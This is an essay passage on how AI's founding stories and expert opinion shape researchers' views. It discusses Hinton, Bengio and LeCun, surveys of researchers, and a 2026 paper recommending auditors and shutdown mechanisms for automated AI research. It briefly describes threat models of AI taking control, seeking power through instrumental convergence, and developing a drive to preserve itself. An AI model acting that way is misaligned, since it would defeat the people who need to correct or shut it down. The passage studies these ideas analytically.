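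Szilard was right about the physics, and his fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time. But acting on that fear helped start the arms race he and his colleagues later tried to prevent. In *Lock down the labs*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quotes the 1939 debate over secrecy to argue that AI companies should guard their research from China. The precedent is mixed, because Soviet spies obtained the most valuable American secrets even after the physicists stopped publishing.

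### What an expert's dismissal is worth

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the story to Fermi in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about Szilard's idea, Fermi replied "Nuts!", meaning that the possibility was remote, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even a renowned expert's first intuitions are a poor guide to drastic change.

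Their version moves straight from Szilard's idea in 1933 to this exchange in early 1939, after the discovery of fission. By Ord's account, Fermi had thought of the chain reaction himself by then. His 10 per cent was a guess at the chance that uranium releases enough neutrons to sustain one, which nobody had yet measured. In March, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, experiments found about two neutrons for each one absorbed. This result does not show that Fermi guessed badly, since events given a 10 per cent chance should happen about one time in ten. Rabi's reply is a better lesson, because people can learn from it how to treat a small chance of disaster without having to think Fermi was foolish.

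In Szilard's later account of the disagreement, Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. Ord has noticed the same confusion in discussions of AI, where engineers who want to be conservative assume slow progress and safety researchers assume fast progress for the same reason.

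Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, used the story of Rutherford and Szilard in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* to argue against betting that human ingenuity will fail. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky paired Fermi's doubts with Wilbur Wright's 1901 remark that powered flight was fifty years away. Ord concludes more generally that prominent experts' dismissal of an idea is much weaker evidence against it than people tend to think.

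These examples are a biased sample, because people remember a dismissal when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 speculative ideas are achievable, and that experts dismiss 5 of those 10 and 80 of the other 90. Historians will have five stories about experts who were wrong. Yet the experts' opinion was useful, because only 5 of the 85 ideas they dismissed, or 6 per cent, are achievable, compared with 10 per cent of all the ideas. If the experts had dismissed only 45 of the other 90, historians would have the same five stories, but the experts' opinion would have been useless, because 5 of the 50 dismissed ideas, or 10 per cent, would be achievable.

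To choose between these cases, we would need to know how many dismissed ideas stayed impossible, and nobody seems to have counted. Some certainly did. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual-motion machines in 1775, and most physicists rejected cold fusion within months of its announcement in 1989. The reactions in Szilard's own patent are another example.

The expert's reason is a better guide than the anecdotes. A physicist who rejects a perpetual-motion machine can point to a law of nature that it would break. Rutherford could say only that no known method worked, and one new discovery was enough to overturn that. Experts who doubt that machines will surpass people are mostly in Rutherford's position, since no known law forbids it. His story is therefore a good reason not to treat the possibility as negligible, but it doesn't show that such machines are likely. It also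 has little bearing on whether they would be dangerous, because Rutherford's mistake was about what people could build.

### Turing's and Wiener's warnings

Some pioneers of computing were worried from the start. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip our feeble powers, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC talk the same year, he said that even if people could keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

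Norbert Wiener, the leading figure in cybernetics, had a more specific worry. In a 1960 *Science* article, he discussed Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had learned to beat Samuel. Wiener argued that if people hand a task to a machine that works too fast to interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He liked to illustrate the point with a horror story in which a couple wish for £200 on a magic paw and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

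Russell quotes both men in *Human Compatible*, and other writers on risk often quote them to show that concern about AI is as old as the field. They are right about the history, which is also evidence against the suspicion that AI companies recently invented the danger for publicity. But confident dismissals of the danger are equally old. Samuel, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, replied to Wiener in *Science* the same year that a machine has no will and can produce only what follows from its program and its inputs.

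These early warnings are also less independent of one another than they look. Turing referred his audience to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel about a country that has banned machines, and I. J. Good, who predicted an intelligence explosion, had worked with Turing during the war. None of them had seen a machine that behaved dangerously. Their arguments deserve attention because they hold up regardless of who made them, as Wiener's does.

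John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid Wiener, but writers on risk have since made Wiener one of the field's ancestors, much as computer scientists did with Turing.

### Hinton leaves Google

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He told Cade Metz of the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He said part of him regretted his life's work, though he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. The excuse is sound for backpropagation, which several other people also developed.

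Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but Yann LeCun did not. Within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed new international measures. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes his explanation that the alarm about AI was loudest "from the developers who designed it", and objects that he treated a divided profession as if its members agreed.

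Even the signatories were divided. The security expert Bruce Schneier explained a few days later that he did not think AI threatened human extinction, and had meant only that the risk was serious in the way that pandemics are. Two months before the statement, Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Hinton had declined to sign the letter because he thought other countries would carry on. The heads of the leading companies agreed that their product might be lethal but continued to build it. All of these people could sign the statement because its single sentence left out how likely the danger was, when it might arrive and what anyone should do.

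### One prize and three opinions

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award and are the heroes of the same story about neural networks, but this shared history evidently does not determine what they think about AI's dangers. Hinton said in late 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years, while LeCun has called the risk smaller than that of an asteroid strike.

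LeCun thinks language models are a dead end, so the dangerous machines do not exist yet, and worrying about them is like asking in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe. He also thinks people want to dominate because evolution made them a social species, and that engineers can give machines other goals. Hinton answers that a machine with almost any goal will find it useful to gain more control, even if nobody gave it a wish to dominate. LeCun could accept this and reply that his preferred design would build limits into the machine's objectives. The dispute then depends on whether engineers can specify such limits reliably, which is the problem Wiener raised. Engineers have not yet done this for systems far simpler than those LeCun hopes to build.

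Hinton and Bengio agree about the danger but favour different remedies. In 2025 Hinton suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. Bengio founded an organisation called LawZero to develop systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own.

In September 2026 both men joined 20 other authors in warning governments about automated AI research in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They write that only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. They recommend that governments place auditors inside AI companies and prepare a way to shut down dangerous experiments. They also suggest limiting how fast AI's abilities grow.

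Dong (董), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, describes the calculation behind the warning. It uses a measure of returns to research effort. As with *r* in the growth model of takeoff, progress becomes explosive when this measure is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9. If research became fully automated and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. Both conditions are uncertain. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the researchers themselves name limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns as possible obstacles.

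Press coverage of the paper shows how much a founder's name counts. The paper's first listed author is Alan Chan and Hinton comes fifth, but Dong's headline presents it as the first paper on the subject by the "AI godfather" Hinton. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, attributes the warning to "AI pioneers", and the Romanian news site HotNews.ro, in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, to the godfathers of AI, though it does note that LeCun, the other godfather, took no part.

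Another author, Andrew Barto, developed reinforcement learning methods with Richard Sutton over many years, and the two shared the 2024 Turing Award for this work. They too have reached opposite conclusions about AI. Barto put his name to a warning that people could lose control of it, whereas Sutton has argued that we should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it.

### What builders know

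Building a system does teach people things that outsiders miss. Hinton changed his mind partly because identical copies of a neural network can each study different material and then combine what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. A large network can share billions of numbers this way, whereas a person conveys perhaps a hundred bits of information in a sentence. Hinton spent decades trying to make machines learn as brains do, so he is as well placed as anyone to notice that machines may now have an advantage.

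Predicting a catastrophe from that advantage also requires assumptions about what the machines will aim at, how companies will use them and whether governments will react in time. Hinton has no special expertise in the last two. His record as a forecaster is also mixed. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would obviously do better within five years, but radiologists are still in demand. He was right that networks would become good at reading scans, but he misjudged the rest of the job and the institutions around it, and forecasting how AI will affect society requires the same kind of judgement.

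The atomic scientists are a useful test of how well builders assess danger. In 1942 Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it could not, and they were right. But before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would add nothing to the explosion. It added more than the form they were relying on, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they had predicted. Ord points out that scientists had less experience with the kind of calculation done in the earlier case, and that wartime secrecy had prevented outsiders from checking it. Only the builders could have raised Teller's question or done the calculation, but their answer was not reliable enough when everyone's life depended on it.

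AI's builders also have a stake in what they say about it. The chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic co-wrote the September paper, signing in a personal capacity. LeCun worked for Meta until late 2025 and then founded a company to pursue his own approach, so he gains if investors lose faith in language models. Hinton gave up a job to speak, which makes him more believable, but calling his invention a threat to humanity also implies that it is important. Bengio wrote in 2023 that he had neglected the risks for years partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. Few researchers admit this, and others may have the same motive without noticing it.

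Campaigners tend to apply this scepticism unevenly. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, tells readers to be sceptical of AI companies' predictions because the companies benefit from hype. It then supports a similar prediction by citing Hinton and Bengio as Turing Award winners and pioneers, though the award is not evidence that they can predict when superintelligence will arrive.

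Fisher and Severini go further, arguing that disagreements about AI's future are mostly philosophical and rest on beliefs about history and technological change. Hinton partly agrees, having attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". But his dispute with LeCun includes technical questions that experiments could help answer, such as whether language models can learn to plan in the physical world. Fisher and Severini's argument applies better to people who expect AI to transform society because they think technology always accelerates.

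### What other researchers think

Surveys can partly check whether the most famous researchers' views are typical of the field. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About two thirds thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. The typical researcher is therefore far more worried than LeCun and rather less worried than Hinton.

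The exact percentages deserve little trust. The median estimate that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 per cent. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so many respondents were probably giving rough impressions. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited to the survey took part, and they answered before AI systems were doing much AI research.

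In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that many different goals give a machine reasons to seek power, which underlies Hinton's reply to LeCun. A researcher can therefore be an expert on AI without having studied the arguments that it is dangerous. The least worried experts tended to know least about these arguments. Perhaps learning them makes people worry, or perhaps people who aren't worried see no reason to read them.

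Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about the scenario in the September paper. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at programming and research for internal use. The most common worries were concentrated power and progress speeding up out of public view. The researchers disagreed about whether governments should set red lines, but almost all wanted more transparency. Twenty-five people cannot represent a profession, but less famous researchers evidently share some of the pioneers' concerns, including the one Chan and his co-authors propose to address with auditors inside the companies.

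## What the stories share, and the evidence that they change beliefs

Each of AI's five founding stories singles out an achievement, leaves out part of what happened, and implies a view of intelligence and of progress.

| Story | Hero | Achievement | What the story leaves out | Intelligence as | Progress through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop | McCarthy and his co-organisers | Naming and founding a field, 1956 | The lack of joint work; Newell and Simon's program; the patrons | Abilities that people can describe exactly | A well-chosen group working together |
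| Logic Theorist | Simon and Newell | A "thinking machine", Christmas 1955 | Shaw, and the months before a computer ran it | Search for the solution to a defined problem | Extending one method to harder problems |
| Perceptron | Rosenblatt, with Minsky and Papert as villains | A machine that learned from examples, 1958 | The lack of a way to train several layers | A skill learned from examples | A correct idea that rivals held back |
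| Backpropagation and AlexNet | Hinton and his students | Winning ImageNet, 2012 | Earlier inventors, the people who labelled the pictures, graphics processors | A function that one network learns | A few believers who persisted |
| AlphaGo and the bitter lesson | Computing power, and later Sutton | Beating Lee Sedol, 2016 | Human games and better algorithms | Search and learning with little built-in knowledge | Ever cheaper computing |

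Four of the stories include a score, such as AlexNet's error rate or AlphaGo's wins over Lee. A score makes a story easy to repeat and hard to dispute. But somebody chose the task beforehand, and a good score cannot show that it was a good test of intelligence.

The stories also present intelligence as a property of a single mind or machine. In them, one program looks for a proof, one network learns, or one player beats another. The people who labelled the pictures, recorded the Go games or paid for the computers appear mainly in historians' corrections to the stories.

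Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, found a similar hero in histories and popular writing about AI. They list five beliefs behind the idea of the thinking machine. One is that computer scientists are "Promethean heroes" who are about to build it. Another is that thinking can be reduced to calculating with symbols. That belief suits the story of the Logic Theorist but not the later stories about neural networks, which kept the hero without this theory of intelligence.

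Unlike the other stories, the bitter lesson has no founder or founding date. Sutton still doesn't give a fully cumulative account, because he names only one cause, computing power, and says little about data or institutions. He also keeps the other stories' single learner and contest with a clear winner.

Since the stories contradict one another about intelligence, they cannot all have pushed researchers in the same direction. A student who hears all five is told both that people can write intelligence down and that they cannot. These contradictions make the stories' influence hard to study, because a good comparison needs people who have heard only one of the stories, and few such people now work in AI.

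### One researcher's testimony

Philip Agre, who finished his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist, described in 1997 how his training had limited what he could think. As a new graduate student he wanted an original thesis topic, but every topic seemed to lead to a few technical solutions that others had already worked out. When he studied how a machine could learn concepts, for example, he kept returning to a mathematical structure that orders all possible definitions. Years later he thought this solution was inescapable only for someone who shared AI's existing ideas about concepts, evidence and learning. He had also got nothing out of reading philosophy, because he treated every text as the specification of a mechanism.

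Agre's best example is the word "plan". In AI it meant a structure of symbols, much like a computer program, that a machine builds and then carries out, but researchers also applied it to anything orderly in human behaviour. Agre kept detailed notes on his own daily routines, such as washing dishes, and concluded that people mostly respond to a familiar setting as they go. His colleagues heard this as a claim that behaviour has no order. He and a fellow student, David Chapman, wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising, but researchers could always redescribe such a program as having knowledge and carrying out plans.

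Agre's account is good evidence that a technical education can narrow someone's idea of intelligence. The idea he absorbed was close to Newell and Simon's, which centred on problem solving inside the head, and it took him years to give it up. But he blames the field's vocabulary, its methods and its demand for working programs, and gives founding stories almost no role. He comes closest to discussing them when he remarks that AI researchers think of their history mainly as a series of computer systems. He was also a dissident looking back, and people who have left a field have some reason to remember it as confining.

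He recalled that a foundation supporting military research paid for his first five years of graduate study without objecting to unusual ideas, and that the laboratory's funding later gave him time to read phenomenology and literary theory. But he suspected that other researchers cited the Pengi paper so often partly because the US military had just become interested in autonomous robots.

### What researchers told other scientists

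*Imagining the thinking machine* examines magazine articles by a much larger group of people. Natale and Ballatore found that the writers regularly borrowed words from other subjects and relied partly on the meanings those words already had. In 1971, for example, *New Scientist* ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" above a report on a robot with a sense of touch. The writers were also often optimistic about the future, sometimes in very specific terms. A 1964 article included a prediction that a single computer would control the traffic in the busier parts of cities within twenty years.

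The third pattern was controversy. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as a brain would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it. Both magazines kept publishing critics, even in the optimistic early 1960s.

These findings are more about promises than about origins. Ballatore and Natale observe that the myth of the thinking machine, unlike many others, is set in the near future instead of the past. They give examples of the three patterns but do not count how often each occurred, so it is hard to tell how typical each one was. They also acknowledge that nobody can now establish exactly who read the magazines.

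Such texts are also difficult to treat as evidence of what researchers believe. Jansen compares AI scientists' manifestos and interviews to corporate mission statements, and lists funding agencies, university administrators and journalists among their intended readers. A researcher who tells a funder that thinking machines are near may believe it or may only want the grant.

### What researchers mean by intelligence

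Surveys can avoid part of this problem by asking researchers anonymously. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues collected complete answers from 303 researchers in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents ticked the criteria that mattered to their own use of the word "intelligence", then those they thought current language models lacked.

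| Criterion | Important to intelligence | Lacking in current models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to new data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability to new environments or tasks | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Solving problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
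| Interacting with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Having a body in a physical environment | 23% | 53% |

No single founding story explains these answers. Most respondents chose both reasoning, which the Logic Theorist represents, and generalisation, which a network must achieve when it learns from examples. Only a little over half chose achieving goals, which is central to the definition Sutton endorses.

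The low figure for having a body looks more like the stories' influence, because none of the five gives bodies much of a role. But Højer and colleagues found that the criteria people chose did not differ significantly between research areas. Neuroscientists have little reason to learn AI's founding stories, so if those stories had shaped AI researchers' ideas of intelligence, the two groups should have answered differently. Perhaps AI's ideas have spread to neighbouring fields since the 1950s. A simpler explanation is that all these researchers share an everyday notion of intelligence that is older than AI.

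The answer options could also have hidden some differences, since people who tick boxes on a list may agree more than they would in their own words. Højer and colleagues drew the options partly from *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which gathers some 70 definitions by psychologists, AI researchers and others. Another 86 people began the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped just before they had to say what intelligence meant to them.

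Researchers disagreed much more about whether today's systems are intelligent. Only 29 per cent of respondents thought so, with the share at about 56 per cent among students and 23 per cent among senior researchers. This gap has at least three plausible causes. Many of the students had entered the field when ChatGPT was its most famous product, while senior researchers had learned older stories. Senior researchers had also seen earlier promises fail, and they know more about how the systems work.

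About 16 per cent of respondents said that creating intelligent technology, the goal of the Dartmouth proposal, was one of their research goals. They were more likely than the others to call current systems intelligent, although the association was modest, at 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adopting the field's founding goal could have this effect, but people who already believe that machines can be intelligent are also more likely to try to build them.

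### Tools, agents and the reading experiment

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined how experts' general picture of AI relates to their view of its dangers. He found two clusters of belief among his respondents. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people will always be able to switch them off. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

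Experts who held the two pictures also differed in what they knew. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15 per cent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. The link between knowledge and worry was weaker than this contrast suggests. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea behind Hinton's reply to LeCun, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. The 21 per cent given in Field's abstract covers only the experts who, according to his results, knew the idea well or fairly well, so more had met it than the abstract suggests.

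Field tested whether a short text could change the experts' pictures of AI, though he did not ask where those pictures came from. The experts rated nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages were by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used for comparison, was from a *WIRED* article that did not discuss catastrophe. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

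Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. Ratings of whether catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 on a five-point scale. With groups of that size, the average ratings for two passages would have to differ by about 0.7 of a point to be statistically significant. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but Field could still easily have missed a small effect.

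The title of Russell's piece, *Myths and Moonshine*, borrows Rutherford's word for atomic power. Field's paper does not reproduce the excerpt, so it is unclear whether the experts read the story of Rutherford and Szilard or only Russell's argument about AI. Even if they read the story, it is about physics rather than the beginnings of their own field.

### Experiments on stories outside AI

Psychologists have shown more directly that the way people describe a discovery affects what others think of it. In *Light Bulbs or Seeds?*, Elmore and Luna-Lucero (2016) compared two common metaphors. Some participants read about an idea that came like a light bulb turning on, while others read, in wording quoted by Time, that "the seed of an idea" took root and bore fruit. One of the inventors they read about was Alan Turing. According to *Metaphors bias perceptions of scientific discovery* (2016), a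 summary of the research, the metaphor affected how good people thought the idea was and how capable they thought its creator was.

The light bulb metaphor resembles a breakthrough account, and the seed metaphor is closer to a cumulative one. A few words can evidently change how outsiders see an inventor, though the effect also depended on who the inventor was. In the Association for Psychological Science's *What's the Big Idea?*, Elmore and Luna-Lucero conclude that metaphors of effort may make it easier for people to see women as capable of innovative ideas. Telling a field's history as a series of sudden inspirations may therefore also affect who seems to belong in it.

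Admiration for sudden ideas is sometimes justified. *The Aha! Glow* reports a diary study of professional writers and physicists, followed by a laboratory experiment. The physicists rated ideas that came to them in a flash as more creative than their other ideas, and valued them more over time. In the laboratory, a stronger feeling of insight went with more correct answers on problems with a single solution. On open-ended tasks, people gave the feeling too much weight. If the pattern holds more widely, a flash of insight is a better sign of quality in proving a theorem than in deciding what a field should try to achieve.

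Stories about scientists can also change what students do. In 2016 Xiaodong Lin-Siegler and colleagues, including Luna-Lucero, published an experiment with 402 high-school students in New York. Some read about the achievements of Einstein, Marie Curie and Michael Faraday, while others read about the same scientists' intellectual failures or personal hardships. Those who read about struggles earned better science grades in the following weeks than those who read only about achievements, and the benefit was greatest for students whose grades had been low. Effects on behaviour that last well beyond the reading are rare in such research. But grades measure effort and understanding, so the students could have improved theirs by working harder, without changing their idea of what intelligence is.

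In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, a cause of present harms or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. One narrative about AI apparently did not displace another. If the same is true of founding stories, a student who learns about AlexNet may add learning to their idea of intelligence without dropping reasoning, much as Højer's respondents ticked both.

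Most participants in these experiments had no professional knowledge of the subject. Field's experts showed little change in belief, perhaps because there were so few of them or because they already had firm opinions. If firm opinions are the reason, founding stories should mostly affect newcomers, and researchers will have to study people in their first months in the field to detect the effect.

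### Benchmarks and funders

A rival explanation for why AI researchers came to think alike does not need founding stories. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, credit a change in how the field judged its work. They base their history on archives, computational analysis, and interviews with researchers, officials and executives.

They argue that in most sciences, a community judges the worth of a result slowly. A few reviewers admit it to a journal, and over the following years other scientists adopt or ignore it after weighing its accuracy, simplicity, cost and theoretical interest. AI worked roughly this way until the late 1980s. By then its rival camps had disappointed their funders, and the US government steered researchers towards tasks of military and commercial interest. It did so through benchmarks, standard tests like the ImageNet contest that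 rank programs by accuracy alone.

This gave funders a quick, clear sign of progress, and newcomers could contribute without taking a side in old theoretical disputes. It also removed any reward for a system that was easier to explain or cheaper to run but slightly less accurate. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning took over after 2012 because it gained more than other methods from large datasets and faster computers, and that technology companies could pay for both. They call the result a monoculture, comparing it to a farm that grows a single, very productive crop.

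They deny that any major intellectual advance was responsible. This is more convincing for AlexNet, whose basic design was decades old, than for the transformer, whose design was new. But the dates support their explanation. Researchers began moving to statistical methods in the late 1980s, when the best-known founding stories still featured Dartmouth and the Logic Theorist. The story of Hinton's vindication could spread only after neural networks had won on a benchmark in 2012.

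Benchmarks explain what researchers work on better than what they believe, since people can evidently spend their careers raising a score without accepting it as a definition of intelligence. The Højer survey came after more than a decade of deep learning, yet most respondents denied that the leading deep learning products were intelligent, and 62 per cent thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

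The two explanations can also be combined, since somebody has to choose the benchmark. Researchers chose chess partly for its prestige, and it then rewarded fast search for decades. A founding story could affect the field in the same way, by making one task look like the obvious next step. Historians could check the proposals and memos that officials and researchers wrote before a benchmark existed. If the writers justified the task by its place in AI's history, the story had some influence. If they wrote only about military needs, costs and available data, Koch and Peterson's explanation is enough.

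Another test would compare researchers in different parts of AI. Those who work where benchmarks are rare have often read the same textbooks as those who work where benchmarks dominate. If the two groups think of intelligence differently, the reward system is the more likely cause. If they agree with each other but differ from people who learned from other textbooks under the same reward system, the stories become a more plausible cause.

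### An experiment that could be run

None of these studies gave AI researchers different accounts of how their field began and then measured their views of intelligence or risk. Such an experiment would not be difficult. Experimenters could write four short, accurate histories of AI of equal length, two beginning with the Logic Theorist in 1956 and two with AlexNet in 2012. In each pair, one history would credit a few people with a decisive insight, and the other would describe the tools, data, money and earlier work that made the result possible.

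First-year doctoral students would each read one history, assigned at random. They would then rank the criteria from the Højer survey and choose a favourite definition of AI. The choice of definition could follow the second survey in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), which gave researchers one example of each of four types. The students would also estimate how likely one company is to get more than a year ahead of its rivals and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

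If the founding achievement shapes students' idea of intelligence, those who read about the Logic Theorist should rank reasoning higher, whichever explanation of progress they were given. If the explanation shapes their expectations, those who read about a decisive insight should think a large lead more likely, whichever achievement they read about. The organisers should repeat the questions several months later, because an effect that fades within a day could hardly explain a profession's beliefs. They could also show the students evidence against the view their history favoured, to see whether they still hold that view.

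The study would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For a fairly small difference of 0.25, that is about 250 people per group. Each comparison would set two of the four histories against the other two, so the same 500 students would be enough for both comparisons. At Field's response rate of 10 per cent, the organisers would have to invite about 5,000.

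They could test Koch and Peterson's explanation in the same study. Before answering the questions, half the students would sketch a research project for a contest that ranks entries by accuracy alone, and the other half for a panel that weighs several merits. If the contest changed their answers about intelligence and the history did not, that would favour the reward system as the explanation.

A clear effect would show that founding stories can change researchers' beliefs, though not that they did so in the past. A null result would be harder to interpret, because most doctoral students in AI have already heard of AlexNet, and a page of text is a weak substitute for years of lectures and conversation. It would help to survey undergraduates before and after their first AI course, at universities whose courses start the history at different points. Because students choose their universities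 and courses, this comparison would isolate the effect of the stories less well than an experiment, but it would test them in the setting where people usually learn them.
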